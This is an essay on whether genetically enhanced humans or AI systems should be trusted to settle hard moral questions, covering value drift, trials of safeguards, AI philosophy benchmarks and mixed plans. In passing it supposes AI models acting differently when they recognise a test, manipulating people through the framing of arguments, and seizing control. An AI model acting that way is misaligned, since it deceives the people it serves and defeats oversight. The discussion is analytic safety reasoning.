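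More intelligent people are somewhat better at recognising emotions. In *Eyes and IQ* (2014), Baker, Peterson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. However, a fraudster can recognise a victim's feelings very well without caring about them.

For social attitudes, Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015) found that more intelligent people were less likely to hold right-wing views (a correlation of −0.20) or to express prejudice (−0.19). Small correlations could matter a great deal if they continued unchanged up to Benson-Tilsen's target:

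| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Average change after a gain of 7 SDs, if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.20 | +1.4 SDs |
| Neuroticism | −0.09 | −0.6 SDs |
| Recognising emotions from eyes | 0.24 | +1.7 SDs |
| Right-wing attitudes | −0.20 | −1.4 SDs |
| Prejudice | −0.19 | −1.3 SDs |

The average person in such a group would be less right-wing than about 92% of people today. If intelligence correlated with kindness at −0.1, the average enhanced person would be less kind than about three quarters of us. Nobody knows whether these trends hold at such high intelligence. Part of the correlations may also come from richer families and longer schooling, and raising intelligence alone wouldn't reproduce that part.

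Comparisons within families suggest that some of the effect on attitudes is real. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) studied more than 300 families in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* and found that siblings with higher scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Genetic enhancement would therefore probably shift political attitudes, and whether that shift would be a correction or a drift away from our values is itself a political dispute.

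Cognitive enhancement might change which groups people are prejudiced against without making them less prejudiced. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) studied attitudes to many groups in a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. People with lower cognitive ability were more hostile to groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, while people with higher ability were more hostile to groups they saw as conservative or conventional. The overall level of prejudice was about the same.

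Intelligent people seem to cooperate more in some experiments. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), Garett Jones reviewed repeated prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. But selfish players also have good reason to cooperate if they will meet again, so we can't infer from these results how intelligent people would treat someone who could never help or hurt them. Ordinary people might be in that position with enhanced people.

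*People who want genius superbabies*, an online discussion, suggests checking whether living people who have very high polygenic scores by chance are unusual in other ways. UK Biobank has about 500,000 participants, and roughly 680 of them should score at least 3 SDs above the mean. Researchers could compare how often these people and other participants volunteer, give blood or care for relatives. But with Herasight's correlation, a score of 3 SDs predicts a gain of only about 20 IQ points, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence about a genome scoring 10 SDs above average.

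### Whether humans come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried about value drift. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that even the smartest humans share our basic prosocial motives, and that enhanced researchers would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, while an AI trained to sound human might have completely different motives. They limit this claim to modest enhancement. They say researchers would need only enough ability to design a trustworthy superintelligence, and wouldn't have to stay sane while their own minds grew millions of times larger.

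This is a good reason to expect enhanced humans to be easier to understand than an unfamiliar AI. But it doesn't guarantee that they would be good, since murderers and tyrants have human brains too. Benson-Tilsen argues that a gain of 7 SDs is modest, but that isn't obvious either. He uses a simple model with 10,000 coin flips in place of genes, where 5,250, 5,300 and 5,350 helpful results are 5, 6 and 7 SDs above the mean. He says that people with 5,250 or 5,300 are psychologically fine, so it would be strange if 5,350 caused major problems. But hardly anyone has ever been 6 SDs above the mean, so he assumes much of what he is trying to show.

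He gives a counterexample himself in *Downside risks of genomic selection*. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. His height came from a hormonal disorder rather than an unusual combination of common variants, but his case suggests that the human body can't cope with extreme height. Any fifty height variants might be harmless together, but a thousand might be disastrous. Human emotions could have similar limits.

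Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher, accepts moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind, which would take people far beyond present human abilities. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that many of the things we value matter to us because we are human, and that radically enhanced people might lose interest in them. In a 2013 article, he considers something close to the hen theory. He thinks cognitive enhancement might produce beings with a higher moral status than persons, who could be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for important benefits, and he concludes that we should not create them. On this view, creating the enhanced philosophers would be wrong even if they made no mistake.

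The American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that intelligence beyond ours would bring higher moral status. He treats personhood as a threshold, so anyone who can understand and respond to reasons in the right way has full moral status, and doing so better does not raise it. Similarly, a brilliant lawyer has no more right to life than a slow one. I find no decisive argument for either view in our ordinary practice.

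Buchanan's threshold fits how we treat one another today, but enhanced people would decide whether to keep it, and they would have the most to gain from dropping it.

Hanson doubts that a shared brain design does much to keep values stable. He argues that human culture can already support a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits, and that uploads would inherit this flexibility. People with brains like ours have practised human sacrifice and have also founded religions that forbid killing insects. Others reply that human biology at least creates strong biases towards certain values, and that technology and economic conditions have driven most long-run social change.

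If Hanson is right, the word "pre-aligned" is too strong. But unenhanced people's values would also change during a forty-year pause, so the fair question is how much drift enhancement would add. Hanson also complains that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint unconvincing but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. Someone who insists that enhanced people keep the values of 2026 should feel it too.

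### Enhancing morality first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008, and again in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that people need moral enhancement as well as greater intelligence. They think it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups cause a catastrophe. Our moral instincts developed in small communities and are poorly suited to such power. They concluded that cognitive enhancement would add to the danger unless effective moral enhancement accompanied it.

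Benson-Tilsen also thinks that harm is easier than help, but concludes that we need more intelligence. The disagreement depends partly on whether one malicious person could do irreparable damage. Suppose 1 enhanced person in 10,000 would try (an invented figure). A team of 300 would have a 3% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 10,000 would have a 63% chance. The wide access that Benson-Tilsen favours would put more people in a position to stop an attacker, but would also make an attacker more likely.

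Moral enhancement is much less developed than even embryo selection, and it raises the questions that the strategy was meant to postpone. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. The drug made them more likely to condemn harming one person to save several in emotionally vivid cases, such as pushing someone in front of a trolley. A deontologist might call this an improvement and a consequentialist might call it damage. The British bioethicist John Harris objects that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away people's freedom to choose well, and he thinks that better reasoning is itself a way to improve morality.

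Removing cruelty is less controversial than adding a particular virtue. One commenter on *Genetic enhancement as a cause area* proposes selecting against the "dark tetrad" of narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and sadism. Almost every moral theory supports this, though the weak link between genes and personality would make it hard to do. Walker, who once hoped for god-like philosophers, told Gizmodo in *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?* that greater intelligence might work well if people also gained self-reflection, modesty and resistance to bias. He now expects the largest benefit from making people happier, because happy people tend to be more prosocial.

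A programme that enhances adults could avoid much of the problem by choosing volunteers who are already kind, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Treatment could still change them, but they would have a better starting point, and no one would need to know how to make people kind.

### Safeguards

Small steps would give people time to notice a change in values. One participant in the discussion about genius babies would ideally raise intelligence by about 10 IQ points per generation and watch the results. At that rate, reaching 7 SDs would take ten or eleven generations, or about 260 years, which is far too slow for the strategy. Doctors could take small steps with adults in months rather than generations.

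People can also miss a large change made in small steps if they compare each group only with the one before. Suppose each group gave 5% less weight to the welfare of unenhanced people than the previous group did. Hardly anyone would notice a single step, but after ten steps the weight would have fallen by about 40%. Supervisors would need to compare every group with the original, unenhanced volunteers.

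Reversing a mistake would be harder than noticing it. Enhanced people who had children with unenhanced partners would pass on about half of their genetic gain, and couples who were both enhanced would pass on nearly all of it. The same participant is therefore too optimistic in saying that regression to the mean would remove most of the effects in one generation. Another participant thinks that enhanced people would want their children to be like them, and could easily gain enough influence to change society's values before anyone decided that enhancing them had been a mistake.

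Enhancing adults would allow a controlled test of whether the treatment changes their values. A programme could recruit 100 volunteers, choose half at random for the treatment, and have both halves study the same philosophy for two years. If only the treated group stopped caring about ordinary people, the philosophy alone would not explain the difference. The volunteers could also record beforehand which changes they would regard as damage, and supervisors could monitor both what they said and what they did, such as whether they still visited a sick parent.

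Such a trial would catch only large changes. With 50 people in each group, it would have about a 70% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in kindness, but only a 17% chance of detecting a fifth of a standard deviation. Finding the smaller difference reliably would take about 800 volunteers. Very able people might also guess what the supervisors wanted to see. And the trial couldn't distinguish drift from a real moral discovery that only the treated group could understand, so it could show that the treatment had changed people's values but not that the change was bad.

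Comparing people enhanced in different ways would help to show why they accepted or rejected the hen theory. If people enhanced through different genetic variants, adult treatments and upbringings all accepted it, the reason would probably not be a side effect of one gene or drug. But they would all be far more able than everyone else, and if that alone made people contemptuous, their agreement would not show that the theory was right. The groups might also be less varied than they seemed. One participant in the discussion fears that most parents would select against autism, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, which would remove some unusual minds that humanity needs.

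Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would also give our distant selves more power to forbid than to command. He says that if our remote descendants would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, we shouldn't fill our lives with it, but we probably should stop people from destroying it. The same rule would let enhanced philosophers halt a project they thought was a terrible mistake, even if they couldn't explain why. But they would need much stronger and more widely understood reasons before anyone acted on a theory that reduced the standing of ordinary humans.

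This would protect people against the hen theory with fairly little drawback, because ordinary humans could keep their rights while they went on studying the argument. The drawback would be greater if the philosophers discovered an urgent duty. Suppose they concluded, for reasons nobody else could follow, that insects suffer terribly in the wild and that humanity should intervene at once. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they could stop a new pesticide, but they couldn't start rescuing wild insects until the rest of us understood why.

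## Leaving the questions to AI, or combining the two

A government that couldn't wait forty years to find out whether it must rescue wild insects might ask an AI instead. AI systems already discuss such questions, and companies release better systems every few months. If AI became better at philosophy than enhanced humans would be, there would be little reason to enhance people to answer these questions.

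### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai gave his reasons for doubting that AI will manage this in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that humans find these questions hard. An AI could be safe in every other respect and still lead people into a bad future by acting on wrong answers. He listed five ways to avoid this, all of them difficult:

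- People solve the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI. They would have to finish ethics, decision theory and much of the philosophy of mind before anyone switched it on.
- People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI. Mathematicians can write down what counts as a valid proof, but nobody can do the same for a good philosophical argument.
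- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulated humans who do the work. It might learn our mistakes too, and faithful simulations of people are probably decades away.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space. Humans then reflect for thousands or millions of years, perhaps with AI's help. The agreement would have to last longer than any government ever has.
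- AIs let their users correct and direct them, and enough users care about philosophy. Their AIs keep them safe and get them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. These users would still need protection from other people's very persuasive AIs, and everyone else might waste their share.

Other people's suggestions of the long reflection and the obedient AIs made Dai slightly more optimistic. Enhancement isn't on his list, but it would give people a better chance of solving the problems, or metaphilosophy, in advance. Meanwhile, AI companies have begun to let AI learn philosophy from humans, more or less by accident, because they train language models on text that contains a lot of it.

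### Why AI may fall behind in philosophy

A company can improve a model at programming by having it write a hundred solutions to a task and running automatic tests on each one. The company then adjusts the model to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

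Nobody can write an automatic test for the right theory of population ethics. A company could pay philosophers to grade the model's answers, but a grader who favours consequentialism may give consequentialist answers higher marks without meaning to. The model would then learn to give answers its graders prefer, which is only partly the same as learning to reason well.

Other kinds of training could make matters worse. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, point out that a model trained hard to please its users may have worse judgement than a less capable one. They also worry that safety training could make models less willing to question widely accepted ideas, as philosophers must.

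An AI could therefore overtake people in science and engineering while remaining a mediocre philosopher. On Forethought's podcast, Dai and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discuss whether this lag is inevitable. The lag would be dangerous because people would have to decide what to do with powerful new technologies before they had better advice about what was worth doing. An AI that recognised its weakness in philosophy could recommend a pause, but it would need good judgement to recognise it.

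### How well AI judges arguments

Cooper and colleagues found a way to test language models on conceptual problems without knowing the answers. Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but both sides often agree about which objections to it are serious. The team collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, and the models rated the same critiques.

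Suppose an expert rates one critique of a text 0.9 and another 0.3. A model loses nothing if it ranks them in the same order, and 0.6 if it reverses them. Random ratings produced an average loss of 0.173. A version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023 was barely better, at 0.158. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a loss of 0.080, less than half the loss from random ratings.

They could still fail on simple cases. One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

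1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what she believes. The experts scored the critique between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, since her beliefs can't all be true unless Bertie really ought to marry Madeline.

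Models did little better when they "thought", writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answered. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with thinking, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. But GPT-5 and o3-pro, which had the lowest losses, were also built to reason at length, so the guess may be too pessimistic.

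The scores have other weaknesses. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and the ranking measures agreement with her, so a model that disagreed with her for good reasons would lose marks. The long critiques that the team wrote were almost always strong, and critiques by models were disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well by recognising who wrote each critique.

Newer models have the same weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. According to Newsroom America, the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

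People who use AI for philosophy are often more impressed. In his February 2026 conversation with Wiblin, MacAskill discusses how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. This is compatible with METR's result. A philosopher who asks for twenty objections to an argument can throw away eighteen bad ones and still benefit from the other two, but only if the philosopher decides which objections matter instead of leaving that to the AI.

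Sounding like a philosopher has long been much easier for AI than judging arguments. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, describes work in which GPT-3 imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell its answers from his more often than chance, but less reliably than the researchers expected. GPT-3 was a weak reasoner by later standards, so a convincing style is poor evidence of good philosophy.

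Popular approval is a poor guide too. In 2025 the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. The same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that several models had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Philosophers are also sensitive to wording, but retraining a model is easier than retraining a profession. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

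### What AI's proofs add

Cooper and colleagues give the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a question that isn't conceptual. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. That same month, METR reported that models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

Mathematicians can check a proof no matter who or what produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that month, the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Anyone who doubts the AI can run Lean, but there is no similar way to check a theory of moral status.

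Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, and the rapid gains in Cooper's data are a reason not to treat the gap as permanent. AI could be improving at both kinds of task, but much faster at those with easily verified results.

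Proofs can help with conceptual problems up to a point. An AI might prove that no way of ranking populations satisfies six conditions that nearly everyone finds plausible. Philosophers have had theorems like this for decades and still disagree about which condition to give up. In decision theory, an AI could prove which of thousands of rules avoid certain traps, but people would still have to decide which traps matter.

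These results weaken part of the case for enhancement. Supporters hoped that enhanced people would follow very long arguments without error and find mathematics that nobody else could, and AI can now do much of this. Enhanced people would be most needed for questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle, but there is least evidence that greater intelligence helps with those questions.

### The case for AI philosophers

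The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the optimistic case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but he gives no date. He also argues that AIs that fell short would still probably get closer to the right answers than humans.

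One argument for leaving these questions to AI is that, once AIs could do philosophy at all, they might make progress in it faster than in biology or physics, because philosophy mostly doesn't require experiments. An AI working on Newcomb's problem, for example, wouldn't have to wait for laboratory results.

Humans know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, not for sound philosophy, but they gained a general ability to reason as a by-product. If humans acquired some philosophical knowledge this way, AIs that people deliberately trained to think clearly should be able to acquire more.

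A sceptic could reply that moral facts depend on our own attitudes, which would explain why we have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this can't explain what we know about time or the existence of God. If moral facts depend on what we'd want under ideal conditions, AIs might even discover them more easily, by predicting what we'd want. An AI without feelings might fail to see why pain is bad, but it would learn human judgements about pain from its training data. If that weren't enough, people could try to build conscious AIs to do the philosophy.

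The analogy with evolution also supports Dai. Evolution gave us a reasoning ability that has produced quantum mechanics and spacecraft, but philosophers still disagree about Anna and Ben's headaches. Human philosophy has therefore lagged behind science and technology, as Dai fears it will with AI.

Lastly, a world with advanced AI could put an enormous amount of intellectual labour into designing better ways to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog considers several designs, but admits that the AIs might already need to be good philosophers to recognise a good one.

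In the "escalating ladder" plan, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and engineers use the grades to train a somewhat better generation. Those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. For example, many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it.

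In his interview with Adelstein on Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse doubts that this repeated self-grading would work as well as it needs to. METR's result gives him some support, since the models lacked the skill of recognising good arguments. Errors could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 90% chance of rewarding better reasoning rather than more persuasive reasoning, and that later generations can't detect an earlier mistake (both assumptions are invented). The chance that none of the first ten generations went wrong would then be 35%. Even perfect grading might not produce agreement if the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian reasoned equally well.

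Bentham's Bulldog finds another plan more promising and credits it to the researcher Carl Shulman. Engineers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple general theories. The engineers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best performer about ethics.

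This would probably eliminate careless and overconfident reasoners, but it might not help resolve Anna and Ben's disagreement. Two AIs could forecast elections and prove theorems equally well, and differ only in whether they give up a moral intuition when it conflicts with a plausible principle. The one that gives it up would agree with Anna, and the other with Ben. Scores in mathematics or forecasting can't distinguish them, because this difference never affects those answers. The post accepts that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and suggests combining the views of several successful AIs.

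It also considers a more modest future in which AIs never solve the deepest problems but become somewhat sharper than the best living philosophers. The blogger thinks present models are better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. Sharper models would probably still miss most of what a perfect answer could achieve, but they might be more thoughtful than the people now making the decisions. That comparison would reasonably matter to a government choosing an adviser for next year, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to make a permanent choice now or wait for better advice.

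### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, sets a lower standard for AIs than reaching the right answers. He sees philosophy partly as a tool for extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people learn what honesty means from ordinary lies and promises, and then have to decide whether it is dishonest to let someone keep a comforting false belief. They compare their intuitions with general principles and revise both until they fit.

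AIs will constantly have to extend concepts to new cases, because they will face decisions that no human has faced. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people may still care a great deal how an AI does it. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to reason in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". Teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. People from different cultures may want AIs to reason differently, and Carlsmith leaves open whose way of reasoning an AI should learn.

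He divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI that is better than humans at everything will, by definition, be capable of human-like philosophy. He thinks it will be harder to make the AI actually reason that way when it could reason in other ways. He accepts that the capability may come late, and that people might need it in earlier systems. This matters a lot for Dai's worry, because the definition doesn't determine the order in which an AI's abilities will arrive.

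Carlsmith rejects the idea that anyone must solve philosophy before building advanced AI, for several reasons:

- He doesn't want anyone to build an AI that rules the universe, so nobody has to give an AI perfect values.
- An AI that uses honesty to regulate its behaviour, without trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to push the concept into bizarre cases.
- The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as wrong.
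- People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and most of them aren't permanent. An AI that is unsure can often ask.

On this view, people only need to take the next few steps well. If that is right, Dai's argument is much weaker, because a good future would not depend on having the answers in advance. The two of them disagree mainly about how long mistakes will remain correctable once AI is powerful.

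Carlsmith is most worried about manipulation. Suppose a citizen asks an AI to explain the arguments about gene editing before a vote. The AI predicts that the citizen has a 70% chance of voting in favour if it starts with a child dying of an inherited disease, and a 40% chance if it starts with discarded embryos (invented figures). The AI has to start somewhere, and it can't solve the problem by asking the citizen which order is fair, because the way it phrases that question will also influence the answer.

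People might also be unable to understand the situation or lack the time to reply. We developed our present ideas about manipulation for parents, teachers and advertisers, who can't predict their audience as well as an AI might. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs systematically manipulated humans, the result could be as bad as any other permanent catastrophe.

To train AIs in human-like philosophy, he suggests collecting excellent examples, especially of people applying principles to real decisions. The best human judges would evaluate the AIs' reasoning, with help from AIs when the work is beyond the judges' own level. Researchers could also examine the models' internals and observe how the models' views change over long reflection. He concedes that ethics may be harder than other subjects that lack quick feedback, because forecasters eventually learn whether their predictions came true and moral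 philosophers never get an equivalent result.

### Comparing the two strategies

| | Enhanced people | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First answers in the 2040s at the earliest, and probably much later | Can argue now; could do years of work in weeks once good enough |
| Inherited values | A human brain and upbringing, which selection or treatment may alter | Human writing, then a company's training; its motives may be unlike ours |
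| Checking of answers | A track record on checkable questions, and disagreement between groups | The same, plus repeated tests on copies and inspection of the model's internal workings |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take back a genome, though others can ignore the advice | People can withdraw a model while they still control it |
| Concentration of power | A chosen team or the families who can pay | A few companies and governments; one model may advise millions of people |
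| What must go right first | A pause of decades and a safe method | An AI that doesn't deceive or seize control, and training that rewards good reasoning |

AI has an overwhelming advantage in speed, but enhanced people have the advantage in values if Yudkowsky and Soares are even roughly right that humans start out "pre-aligned". AI would also be easier to test, because researchers can ask a model the same moral question a thousand times in different words, while a person would remember being asked before. But a model might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

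The AI strategy becomes harder to reverse as people hand over more decisions. In the Forethought interview, Adelstein argues that handing the most important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He and Moorhouse discuss elected AI representatives, political rights for digital minds and a gradual loss of human control that nobody formally chooses. They also consider whether humans should be able to take control back or bind themselves to the AIs' decisions. People who kept control could correct an AI's mistakes, but their prejudices could also lead them to overrule it when it was right. The same problem arises with enhanced philosophers, though AIs running an economy would probably be harder to remove than a few hundred advisers.

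Enhancement spreads mistakes more slowly than AI does. If a clinic's method made children slightly callous, it would affect the children born there, and other people could respond over the following decades. A company that made the same error in training a popular model could spread it to all of the model's users within a day. If somebody noticed the error, the company could also release a correction the next day.

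Several objections apply equally to both strategies. If a conceptual problem has no answer, neither a cleverer human nor a cleverer machine will find one. If answers exist but depend on intuitions, both will start from intuitions they got from others, humans through genes and upbringing and machines through training data. Neither could prove a theory of value to people unable to follow the argument. Anyone who rejects enhanced philosophers' authority because expertise doesn't confer a right to rule should reject an AI's authority for the same reason.

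If several AIs agreed on a moral view, it might only be because they had learned from much the same text and the same kind of graders. Enhanced people from similar families might likewise share a blind spot. Agreement between the enhanced people and the AIs would be stronger evidence, because they would have approached the question differently. The two groups still wouldn't be fully independent, since the AIs would have learned from human writing and the enhanced people would have grown up talking to AIs.

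Both strategies could also produce answers that are too conventional. Moorhouse and Adelstein discuss the danger that people will reject any moral conclusion that seems weird to them, and so make something mediocre permanent. Engineers might retrain a model whenever its output included the claim that insects matter morally, and the directors of an enhancement programme might stop funding a philosopher who made the same claim.

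The two approaches differ most in their worst outcomes. Enhanced people might drift from our values or grab power, but there would be few of them, and they would need food, allies and decades. A misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it. This is a good reason to prefer enhancement if people can secure a long pause in AI development. Without a pause, they will have AI whether or not they enhance anyone, and their main choice will be how much effort to put into making it reasonably good at philosophy.

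### Mixed plans

One way to combine the strategies is to use AI to speed up research on enhancement. People would then have to trust the AI's designs. Suppose a model recommends 700 edits to an embryo's genome. Geneticists could confirm that each variant is common and has no known harmful effect, but they couldn't test every combination. If thirty of the edits also made people more deferential, researchers might not notice until the first enhanced adults turned out to be unusually willing to believe AIs. A bias in the genetic data would be enough to cause this, even if the model weren't misaligned. A second laboratory could catch some of these errors by having an unrelated model choose variants from different data, but it would miss any errors the two models shared.

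Carlsmith proposes a longer sequence, in which people first build AIs that don't go rogue and use them for work that doesn't require very human-like judgement, including much of the research on alignment. People would then use those AIs to find ways of handling the more delicate questions. These might include building AIs that reason in a more human way, relying more on ordinary human thinking, or pursuing whole brain emulation and other forms of enhanced human cognition so that enhanced humans could work on alignment.

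This plan has a big advantage over pure postponement, since nobody would have to hold back all AI for decades while children grew up. It could also make uploading possible much sooner if AI turned out to be good at neuroscience. In the meantime, governments would need to put off decisions such as how to divide up space.

But researchers couldn't postpone the problem of manipulation, because they would be talking every day to very capable AIs that Carlsmith worries could manipulate them. They would depend on the AIs' advice about which details of a brain to copy and when an upload was good enough. An AI with slightly distorted values could steer those choices without breaking any obvious rule, and the uploaded philosophers might then approve of the result. The plan therefore leaves people trusting early AIs about fair influence over other minds, a subject Carlsmith considers poorly understood.

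Dai's version relies on more than one pause. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion argued that a pause would be far more useful, plausibly ten times more, once AI was capable enough to help with the problems. Dai replied that an early pause could make a later one more likely, because governments would already have the institutions and the precedent. If they ended the first pause only after someone had built aligned AIs competent in philosophy and strategy, those AIs could help people use the next pause well. Enhancement research could continue through both pauses.

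Somebody would then have to certify that an AI was philosophically competent. METR's tests and Cooper's ratings can measure whether a model recognises good and bad arguments about as well as human experts, but no existing test can show that the model is right when it disagrees with the experts. Governments would also have to trust one another, and their successors, to stop a second time, when AI would be more profitable and more useful in war.

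In the remaining plan, unenhanced people would keep working on the questions and making the decisions, using AI to reason better. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset partly for this purpose. A panel of citizens studying whether fish suffer would ask a model for the best objections to each position, the replies to those objections, and an assessment of which replies succeed, then reach its own verdict. A single person could then explore much more of Dai's tree of arguments than a lifetime of reading would allow.

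Two AIs could also debate in front of the panel, each pointing out the other's mistakes. Researchers have worked on this idea since 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. It can fail when an argument is very long. If one step in a thousand is wrong, the honest AI may suspect the conclusion but be unable to find the faulty step, so the panel will see no flaw in an impressive argument. Cooper and colleagues expect this problem to be at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, which is one reason they ask raters to score how clear a critique is.

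The panel members would also still favour their own side and tire of long arguments, and some might care more about impressing one another than about fish. If some answers are beyond any human mind, as Walker suspects, better assistance won't help people find them. But if the main obstacles are too little time and too few people working on the questions, it could help a great deal, and people can start now.

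The panel would have to trust the AI to choose which arguments to show them and in what order. They could partly test this by having half the panel hear the case for fish suffering first and the other half hear it second, with models from rival companies preparing the material for each half. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, the panel would know not to rely on either. If they agreed, it could still be because all the models had picked up the same slant from the same books.
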